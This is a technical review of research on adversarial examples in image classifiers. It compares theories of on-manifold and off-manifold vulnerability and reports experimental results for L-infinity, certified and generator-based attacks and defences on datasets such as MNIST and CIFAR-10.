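Training may never have changed A's weights on the blank coordinates. In gradient descent, the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so if that input is always zero, the weight keeps its random initial value.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ directions unused. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

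$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons active on the image in question. The more directions the data leave unused, the steeper the score is in those directions. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short perpendicular change flips the answer, with a length that scales as $\sqrt{d/\ell}$. Its direction, apart from the sign, is the same for every image. That second proof requires many more unused directions than neurons, a condition they put down to their proof technique.

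Two simple remedies are to start with smaller weights, which leaves less behind in the unused directions, and to use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so gradually removes what is there. Melamed and colleagues tried the first on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. The attacker then had to make larger changes perpendicular to the data, which means the flaw seen in classifier A was reduced. Smaller starting weights had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace, which exploit flaws like B's.

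Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that leftover weights cannot be the main cause, because standard results about where gradient descent ends up imply that their influence vanishes if training runs long enough. In their model, the data form clusters with $d$ intrinsic dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions, and each cluster also has a small random offset in the larger space. These offsets help distinguish the training clusters, so the network learns to use them and stays sensitive to the extra directions however long it trains.

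Their main theorem shows that as the dimension gap $g = D - d$ grows, the L-infinity size of a perpendicular change that suffices to fool the network goes to zero. For a change along the manifold, the L-infinity size settles at a level that depends on $d$. The L2 length of the perpendicular change also levels off. The attacker spreads roughly the same total length over more coordinates, so each coordinate moves less. An L-infinity limit restricts only the largest movement in any single coordinate, so spreading the change makes the limit much easier to meet.

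The theorem gives upper bounds on the size of the smallest attack, so it does not prove that on-manifold attacks have to be large. In the simulations of Haldar and colleagues, the L-infinity size of on-manifold attacks also fell towards zero, which they attribute to the random directions they used to place the signal in the larger space.

Their experiments on images fit the theory better. They framed handwritten digits with a grey border, whose pixels never vary, like the 98 blank coordinates. An attacker needed a smaller change when the border was wider. They also trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 to 320 pixels a side. The number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the classifiers reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool at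 the same epsilon.

An earlier account puts the blame on missing data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, use the word codimension for the same gap, here $d - k$ for a $k$-dimensional manifold in $d$ dimensions. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold. Adversarial training checks it only inside balls of that radius around the training points $X$. For L2 balls, the share of the tube that these balls cover is at most of the order of

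$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2} \frac{\varepsilon^{k}\,|X|}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of training points and $\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal{M})$ the volume of the manifold. With $k = 20$, doubling the codimension divides this bound by about a thousand.

High codimension makes some classifiers fragile but not others. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two classes on parallel planes and trained a network adversarially on 450 points. They could still find adversarial examples within the training radius, and this became easier as they added blank dimensions, in which the data do not vary. Training the network on 6,498 points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, needed only the original 450 to get everything right. Moving a point along the blank dimensions does not change the label it receives, because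 its distance to the training points of both classes increases.

Haldar and colleagues are more optimistic about adversarial training. Adding a ball around every training image gives the data the full dimension of the space, which closes the gap and, in their framework, should remove perpendicular attacks altogether. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish dimension from coverage, since a few balls have full dimension but may still leave most of the tube uncovered. Both accounts imply that adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the 300 million synthetic images used to train the top RobustBench entry are consistent with that.

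All three theories explain how a network can, like classifier A, be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong just beside it. Haldar and colleagues even assume that, given enough data, a network's decision boundary follows the human one along the manifold. An on-manifold attack strong enough to fool the network would then tend to fool a person too. Classifier B violates this assumption where $v$ is large and data are scarce.

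### When classes overlap along the manifold

Compressing data to remove unused dimensions does little for robustness in practice, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole problem. Principal component analysis, for instance, keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, and would turn classifier A into the harmless score $u$. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why this kind of compression generally helps so little.

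They redefine "on-manifold" as a direction in which the data vary a lot, and "off-manifold" as one in which the data vary little, even if that small variation is useful. In their example, a classifier distinguishes birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. To get those cases right, the classifier also needs a low-variance feature, the presence of a beak, which it would lose if the low-variance features were deleted.

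The difficulty is that gradient descent learns such features slowly. The step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one. In the low-variance direction the loss is nearly flat, and the same step makes hardly any progress. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with

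$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\parallel}}{\sigma_{\perp}}\right)^{2}$$

where $\sigma_{\parallel}$ and $\sigma_{\perp}$ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of feature. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, the beak takes about a hundred times as long.

The loss falls quickly to a level set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, then falls slowly. If the overlap is small, that level is close to zero and training appears to have finished. At that stage, the boundary separates the training data but passes very near some points, so a small change to a low-variance feature is enough to move them across it. If the classes do not overlap along the manifold, the quickly learned features are sufficient and this problem does not arise.

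Unlike the theory of leftover weights, this account predicts that ordinary training will produce a robust classifier if it continues long enough. Haldar and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature. Accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 0.3 rose to about 80% without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they report about 60% accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 epochs with a standard optimiser. Networks with batch normalisation, a very common component that rescales the signals inside a network, showed no such gain.

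The 60% figure for CIFAR-10 needs testing with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. It comes from projected gradient descent, which Croce and Hein showed can stall when a classifier's output scores become extreme. Training for thousands of epochs at nearly zero loss is likely to produce such scores. The theory of slow learning may be right even if the figure falls well below 60% under AutoAttack.

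Adversarial training fits the theory without that difficulty. Moving every training image by up to epsilon in all directions increases the variance of the low-variance features. This narrows the ratio above and speeds up learning where it was slowest.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

The theories so far concern the neighbourhood of the data. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole of image space instead. Formally, their perceptual manifold, the set of inputs that a network confidently accepts as class $c$, is

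$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for input $x$. To collect samples from this set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of $c$, stopping once it passes 0.9.

They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

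$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in $n$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio equals $n$. For networks, the nearest-neighbour estimate is only a lower bound.

| CIFAR-10 images in one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
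| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The pattern held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with dimension falling as L-infinity robust accuracy rose. On ImageNet, a standard network accepted a set with more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the natural images of a class. CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, gave similar figures, and its set for a string of gibberish was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

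Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the "cat" set fills almost all the available directions, then any image of a dog should lie close to some input that the network confidently labels a cat. They illustrate the geometry with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images of $D$ numbers. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

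$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^{2}$$

with $R$ a measure of the ellipsoid's average radius. For CIFAR-10 sizes this distance falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. Actual networks followed the same trend. The distance from random noise to the accepted set was largest for the most robust networks and shrank towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and closely tracked the distances from noise.

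Three features of the method complicate the interpretation:

- **The word "dimension".** A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any input above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood in every direction that is also above 0.9. In the strict geometric sense every one of these sets has 3,072 dimensions, including those of the robust networks. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions.
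- **The starting point.** If a network needs only a tiny nudge to see a cat in random noise, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise, and noise has a participation ratio near 3,072. Part of the link between dimension and distance therefore comes from the sampling procedure.
- **The threshold.** Robust networks typically give 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often give at least 95%. Requiring 90% from both sets a harder condition for the robust ones and probably makes their accepted sets smaller.

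The geometry also doesn't make a low dimension strictly necessary for robustness, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest it is. In the worked example, the classifier that scores $u$ alone withstands both attacks, even though it accepts any values in the other 99 coordinates and its accepted set therefore spreads over almost every direction. It is safe because that set lies far from images of the other class. The correlation across the 18 networks is evidence about the networks people train, but it doesn't show that every robust defence must have a low dimension.

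### What L-infinity training achieves beyond its own limit

The perceptual-manifold results are nonetheless some of the best evidence in favour of L-infinity training. The networks were trained only on changes of a few brightness levels around real images, yet they also came to accept fewer kinds of noise. The participation ratio, measured starting from noise far from any photograph, fell by more than 90%. In the most robust networks, some samples also began to resemble the intended class. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its accepted sets had the lowest dimensions (between 80 and 140). A network with 43% robust accuracy still had dimensions above 1,300 for every class, and its samples looked like noise.

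For a linear classifier it is easy to see where the improvement comes from. The inner maximum of adversarial training has an exact solution, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; L\Big(y\,s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|\Big)$$

where $a_i$ are the weights and $L$ is a loss that falls as the margin $y\,s(x)$ grows. Every weight now costs some margin. Classifier A's weights on the blank coordinates cost 4.9 and contribute nothing on natural images, so training has every reason to remove them. Classifier B's weight on $v$ costs 0.03. If $v$ happens to help a little on the training set, that penalty may be too small to discourage its use. L-infinity training would thus repair A thoroughly and put only slight pressure on B.

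The perceptual-manifold study does not show whether real networks behave like B, because it measures how much noise a network accepts, not how the network responds when a truck changes colour. One result suggests that the improvement is partial. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the accepted sets with those of natural images, and even for the most robust networks the two agreed only slightly better than chance. These networks reject much more noise than standard ones but have not learned which ways of varying an image are natural.

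In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) measured the two kinds of sensitivity separately. They started from the observation that the gradient of a standard classifier's output with respect to the pixels looks like static when displayed as a picture, while a robust classifier's gradient often traces the object. Researchers call gradients that trace the object perceptually aligned.

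Their explanation rests on a short calculation. Add random noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel. The expected squared change in the output $f$ is then about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. Keep only the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold, and the expected squared change is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\perp} f\|^2$. The ratio

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\perp} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

therefore describes two things at once: how much of the classifier's sensitivity is off the manifold, and how much of its gradient points off the manifold. A classifier that is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold, where it resembles a natural change to the image. In the worked example, counting the whole plane of $u$ and $v$ as the manifold, the ratio is 96% for A and zero for B. Displayed as a picture, A's gradient would light up 98 pixels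 that are always blank.

To test this on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, projected random noise onto it or perpendicular to it, and recorded how far the classifier's output moved. They used several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths, and found three regimes:

1. With little or no robust training, classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise.
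2. With more of it, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Accuracy remained good, and the gradients looked most like natural image structure.
3. With still more, on-manifold sensitivity fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply along with it.

Training reduces sensitivity off the manifold first because doing so doesn't lower accuracy on natural images, whereas reducing sensitivity along the manifold makes the classes harder to tell apart. A's weights differ from B's for the same reason.

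The experiment used random noise rather than an attack, and its adversarial training used an L2 limit instead of an L-infinity one. It also tested only small steps, while an on-manifold attack may take large ones. Within those limits, it supports the view that robust training mostly improves behaviour off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues call for rethinking standard robustness benchmarks, which do not distinguish on-manifold from off-manifold robustness.

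Robustness along some on-manifold directions is desirable, even though accuracy falls steeply in the third regime. That measurement combines two kinds of direction. Losing sensitivity to $u$ destroys accuracy, but a classifier can lose sensitivity to $v$ without becoming less accurate, and doing so would protect B from the attack that always fools it. Srinivas and colleagues similarly distinguish between signal, the parts of an image that carry information about its class, and distractor, the parts that do not. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely in the signal. They also added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits and found that noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, disturbed an adversarially trained network much less than a standard one. So robust training can reduce reliance on some natural-looking distractors, at least when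 the disturbance is random noise, though a deliberate search through changes of colour or pose is a harder test.

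## Whether on-manifold failures are ordinary test errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is "essentially generalization", the ability to classify new images from the same source as the training data. An attacked image on the data manifold could have appeared in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary test error, which the attacker found by searching. If that is right, an on-manifold benchmark measures accuracy rather than security, and a larger test set would measure the same thing.

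The argument could support the modest conclusion that on-manifold failures are mistakes about natural images, and that more training data tends to reduce them. It could also support the stronger conclusion that a classifier's test error determines how often on-manifold attacks succeed, which, unlike the first, would make the benchmark redundant.

### Test error and attack success

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. They compared test error with the on-manifold success rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack finds an error. This rate excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack, so a higher test error does not automatically raise it.

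| Dataset | Generator | Link between test error and on-manifold success |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic letters A to J | Exact formula | Strong |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | Learned, one per class | Strong |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Learned, one per class | Weaker |
| CelebA (faces, labelled male or female) | Learned, one per class | Present, although most attacked faces look unrealistic |

More training images lowered both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. But under ordinary training, the success rate of L-infinity attacks, which alter pixels directly, stayed roughly constant. Other network designs gave the same pattern.

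To explain the difference, Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold. For each attacked letter, they kept the font and class fixed and searched the formula's settings for the closest image it could produce. The search almost always returned the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was about the size of the attacker's whole change. This means the attack had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold with a flat space spanned by 50 neighbouring images and got the same result.

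Some of this follows from the number of dimensions, since even random noise over 784 pixels would keep more than 99% of its length after losing its component in the six directions that the search could vary. The measurement shows that pixel attacks do not concentrate in the manifold's directions, but it does not show that the classifier is robust to changes in those directions. Stutz and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the manifold wherever the loss is constant along it. However, an on-manifold attack cannot increase the loss in such regions, so the proof covers only regions where the classifier already withstands one.

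They attribute the weaker link on Fashion-MNIST to the generator, whose attacked images are not close enough to real test errors. The CelebA results make this less convincing, because the link held there even though most of the attacked faces were unrealistic. It also held on digits when one generator was used for all classes and some attacked images had changed class. The argument for the link assumes that the attacked images could occur naturally with their original label, but the link apparently holds even when some could not. More data may simply improve a classifier on many inputs near the training images, whether or not those inputs could occur naturally.

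Unlike test error, the success rate also depends heavily on the attack, including its latent budget. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele tried two more attacks on EMNIST networks with test errors of a few percent. Projected gradient descent with an L2 latent budget of 0.3 succeeded on roughly 0% to 3% of images. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalises large latent changes but sets no fixed limit, succeeded on more than half. It also ran for 120 steps instead of 40, and some of its images may be less natural.

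### Average error and worst-case error

Test error is an average over natural images, whereas an on-manifold attack looks for the worst image near each one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, define the two quantities separately. For a classifier that answers with the sign of its score $f(x)$, and labels $y$ of +1 or −1, they are

$$R_{\text{std}} = \Pr\big[f(x)\,y \le 0\big]$$

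$$R_{\text{in}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\,y \le 0\big]$$

The standard risk $R_{\text{std}}$ is the average error. For the in-manifold risk $R_{\text{in}}$, $x$ is a failure if the classifier is wrong anywhere on the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The in-manifold risk can't be lower than the standard risk, because $x$ itself is one of the points considered, but it can be far higher. Zhang and colleagues bound the total risk from small L2 changes by a sum that includes both risks and two further terms for changes that leave the manifold.

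A one-dimensional example shows how much test error and on-manifold adversarial error can differ. Suppose the images of one class form a circle of circumference 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of it. An attacker can move each image by 0.05 in either direction.

- If the errors form a single stretch, the attacker can reach it from 11% of the circle, and the worst-case error is 11%.
- If they form ten evenly spaced stretches of 0.1% each, every point on the circle is within reach of one, and the worst-case error is 100%.

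Suppose each of the ten stretches were a tenth as long. The average error, which is the usual measure, would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the worst-case error would still be 100%.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that preserve the true label. In its experiments, the error under attack falls to the ordinary test error as the allowed perturbation shrinks to zero, and rises to one as the perturbation grows. The boundary error, the part of the error under attack that ordinary test error does not account for, increases with overparameterisation (more parameters relative to the data).

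### Rare errors on two spheres

In a high-dimensional space, most points lie close to an error, even when the errors are arranged favourably. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with two classes of artificial data, which lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The spheres are the data manifold, so an attacker who keeps a point's distance from the centre fixed stays exactly on the manifold and cannot change the true class.

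Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on the average distance $d$ from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of an inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, then approximately

$$d \;\le\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The limit applies to any classifier. Errors are farthest from the average point when they all sit in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions, though, almost all of a sphere's area is near its equator, so a cap that holds 1% of the area reaches nearly that far. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

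A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points, by comparison, were 1.25 apart. The distance of 0.18 is not surprising, because under the formula, the average distance to an error is at most 0.23 when the error rate is one in ten million.

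A simpler network makes the cause visible. It puts a point $z$ on the inner sphere in the wrong class when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1$$

The squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$ is a weighted average of the learned numbers $\alpha_i$. At a random point, the weights are spread over all 500 coordinates, and the values of $\alpha_i$ that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can shift the weight onto a few coordinates where $\alpha_i$ exceeds 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 values were outside the range that guarantees correct answers on both spheres, yet the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

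Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The training objective rewarded the lower average without penalising the higher worst-case loss. However, the same network learned a perfect solution from an ordinary start when it had unlimited fresh data, which fits the view that on-manifold failures are failures to generalise.

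The sphere results also come close to supporting the bold conclusion. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical limit, so the error rate nearly determined that distance. But in the most accurate networks, the error rate was too small for a test set to measure, and only the attack could find the remaining errors.

Real images probably don't behave the same way. The spheres have hundreds of dimensions, whereas the estimate for a CIFAR-10 class was about 20. With $n = 20$, the formula gives a limit of about 0.5 at 1% error, which is no longer a small move on a sphere of radius 1. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with their attack below 100 dimensions.

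They also examined MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, using L2 distance between images. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of only 1.3. A low error rate on digits therefore does not force errors to be nearby, and the network's errors were about five times closer than they needed to be. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and concludes that the result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

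### Equal accuracy with unequal robustness

The conclusion that on-manifold failures are ordinary test errors fails if two classifiers have the same test error but very different on-manifold robustness. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report such a pair in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. Their main attack runs projected gradient descent on the latent code of a generator that also receives the class label. They applied it to classifiers trained in four ways. The table gives accuracy in percent, where "pixel" means an L-infinity attack and "latent" means the on-manifold attack.

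| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, pixel | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, pixel | CIFAR-10, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Adversarial, pixel | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| Adversarial, latent | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| Adversarial, both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

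On MNIST, the standard classifier and the one trained on latent attacks differ by 0.19 points on unaltered images and by 86 points under the latent attack. On CIFAR-10 the two measures even move in opposite directions. Training on latent attacks lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 13 points and raised accuracy under the latent attack by 23. (On ImageNet it raised both.)

These results are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues. Adding data to a fixed training method tends to reduce average and worst-case error together, while changing the training objective can alter one without the other. Stutz and colleagues tested several training methods, but their training sets varied so much in size that data alone could explain much of the link between the two errors. Robustness benchmarks compare defences, which differ mainly in how they train the classifier, so the comparison by Xiao and colleagues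 is more relevant to benchmarks.

Some of the 86 points may reflect familiarity with the generator's flaws, because the classifier trained on latent attacks had seen many of the generator's images and the standard one had seen none. The results table doesn't include accuracy on unattacked reconstructions, which would show how much. The bold conclusion fails even if this objection is right, since accuracy on real digits doesn't predict the on-manifold score under either explanation. But it remains unclear whether the score measures a response to natural variation or to one particular generator.

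Xiao and colleagues' other approximation needs no generator. They computed the directions in which the training images of each class vary most, and restricted an L2 pixel attack to those directions. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the 500 directions of greatest variation, 22% when it used the 500 of least variation, and 5.27% when it used all 3,072. With the same limit on perturbation size, the attack therefore lowered accuracy more in the high-variance directions than in the low-variance ones. However, 500 directions are far more than the roughly 20 dimensions estimated for a class, so the high-variance attack is only loosely "on-manifold".

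Xiao and colleagues conclude from both approximations that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. But against standard classifiers, the generator-based attack beat the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and not on MNIST or ImageNet, where accuracy was 0.26% under the generator-based attack and 0.00% under the pixel attack. The comparison also depends on the chosen budgets (on MNIST, 0.3 for pixels and 1 for the generator's latent code), which again have no common scale.

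Their theory helps to explain the pattern in the table. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and that training fits a mean and a variance for every direction. The loss grows as a point becomes less likely under the fitted distribution. In a slightly simplified version of adversarial training with an L2 pixel limit, the fitted variance in a direction with true variance $\lambda$ grows by the factor

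$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{L\lambda}}$$

where $L$ is a number that falls as the attacker's budget rises. The factor is 1.87 when $L\lambda = 2$ and only 1.02 when $L\lambda = 100$. Pixel-based training therefore adapts mostly to directions in which the data hardly vary, and largely ignores those along the manifold. A latent attack moves farther where the data vary more. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, training against it enlarges every variance along the manifold by the same factor.

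Xiao and colleagues also prove that a latent attack raises the loss even when the model has learned the exact distribution. This is compatible with the view of Stutz and colleagues, because the loss can rise without any image becoming an on-manifold adversarial example under their definition. A classifier that knows the exact distribution always picks the more probable class, so if an attack changes its answer, the correct answer has changed as well, and the definition excludes that image.

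The case against the bold conclusion therefore rests on the experiments, especially the MNIST pair, and they are enough to reject it. The modest conclusion still holds. On-manifold failures are a kind of generalisation error, and more data tends to reduce them, but one cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy how close they are to a typical image. An on-manifold benchmark can measure something that a test set of practical size would miss.

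### What a random search would show

Whether a particular on-manifold score does so depends on how common the errors are within the latent budget. To estimate this, the evaluator randomly draws codes for each test image within the same budget as the attack, decodes them and records the classifier's answers. Let $r$ be the share of codes within the budget that produce an error. For pixel noise, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) distinguishes average-case robustness, which is the probability of a correct answer (corresponding to $1 - r$ here), from adversarial robustness, which depends only on whether that probability is below one.

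The chance that $K$ random draws include at least one error is

$$1 - (1-r)^K$$

With 40 draws, one for each step of the attack by Stutz and colleagues, this is 87% if $r$ is 5%, but only 0.4% if $r$ is 0.01%. A good gradient search might find an error in both cases. Comparing the two searches, and checking the reconstruction first, separates several explanations for a low score:

- **The classifier already fails on the reconstruction.** The search has added nothing.
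- **Random draws find errors almost as often as the gradient search.** Errors are common among the generator's images, and the benchmark mostly measures average accuracy on them.
- **The gradient search finds errors and random draws rarely do.** Errors are rare but close to many images, so ordinary test accuracy says little about them.
- **Random draws find errors where the gradient search fails.** The gradient search is too weak, and its score overstates the classifier's robustness.

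The last case reflects a distinction that Huang (2026) draws in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* between how much of the data lies near a failure and whether a particular attack can reach it. Huang points out that robust accuracy and attack success rates each capture only part of this structure.

The standard MNIST classifier of Xiao and colleagues fell to 10.74% accuracy under attack, and the baseline, its accuracy under single random draws, would show why. If the baseline stayed near 98%, the drop would be a worst-case weakness. If it fell to 30%, most of the drop would come from ordinary errors on generated digits.

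The gap between gradient search and random draws depends on the length of the code. A random change to a code with thousands of numbers has only a small component in any one harmful direction, so gradient search will usually have a large advantage. Diffusion models have codes this long, so a wide gap is expected for them, and comparing the gap across classifiers is more informative than measuring it for one.

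Training experiments offer indirect evidence that the gap is real. Stutz and colleagues found that training on random latent changes was not effective, while training on adversarial ones improved generalisation on the synthetic letters. If random changes had produced the same errors as attacks, the two kinds of training should have had similar effects. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly reports that training on perturbations drawn from a fixed distribution does not make classifiers robust enough to challenging ones.

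## How L-infinity defences fare against on-manifold attacks

L-infinity training mainly reduces a classifier's sensitivity to changes that move an image off the data manifold, so it should help less against an attacker who searches a generator's outputs than against one who changes pixels directly. Most tests since 2018 support this. The size of the difference is much less certain, because researchers count successes in different ways and rarely attack both a robust and a standard version of the same network.

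### Certified and adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues began with two MNIST classifiers that have certified defences. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a given L-infinity limit, called epsilon, can make the classifier misclassify a particular image. The stronger classifier, by Kolter and Wong, has certificates at an epsilon of 0.1 for all but 5.8% of the training images, so attacks within that limit can succeed on at most that share. Song and colleagues also give this figure for the test set. For the other classifier, by Raghunathan and colleagues, the bound is 35.0%.

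For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that the target classifier got wrong, without adding pixel noise. Five crowd workers labelled each image, and the attack counted as a success if the majority chose the intended digit. The success rate was 88.8% against Kolter and Wong's classifier and 86.6% against the other classifier. The majority vote was right for 99.6% of real MNIST images, so careless labelling explains little of the shortfall from 100%.

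The 88.8% is the share of fooling images that still show the intended digit, not the share of digits on which the classifier fails. It ranges from 57.3% for 1s to 96.3% for 8s. A 1 is a single stroke, and perhaps the search had to distort it so much to fool the classifier that people no longer saw a 1.

An attacker who may exceed the certified limit can also defeat these classifiers without a generator. Song and colleagues ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with an epsilon of 0.2 on Kolter and Wong's classifier, and the attack succeeded on 83.5% of images. With an epsilon of 0.31, it succeeded on 86.0% of images against the other classifier. So the classifiers are weak just outside the region their certificates cover, against both pixel changes and generated images. The generated images were harder to spot, though. When people saw an attacked image next to a real digit, they picked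 out the pixel attack on Kolter and Wong's classifier 87.6% of the time and the generated image 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

In the same work, Song and colleagues tested three adversarially trained classifiers, this time choosing the wrong class in advance. They made 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong classes. The table gives percentages, and success on generated images again means that people saw the intended class.

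| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | Success of projected gradient descent | Success, generated images | Success, generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, by Mądry and colleagues | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| House numbers | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| Faces, labelled male or female | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The house-number classifier was not very robust, since an ordinary pixel attack fooled it on 59.9% of images. The other two classifiers resisted pixel attacks well, but generated images still fooled them. Adding noise raised one success rate and lowered another, so the attack's success seems to have come mostly from the generator.

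These figures don't include a standard classifier under the same attack. The closest substitute is a transfer test, in which Song and colleagues took the images that had fooled the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, kept those to which people gave the intended label, and tested five other classifiers on them.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, generated images | Accuracy, generated images with noise |
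|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, standard training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, standard training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

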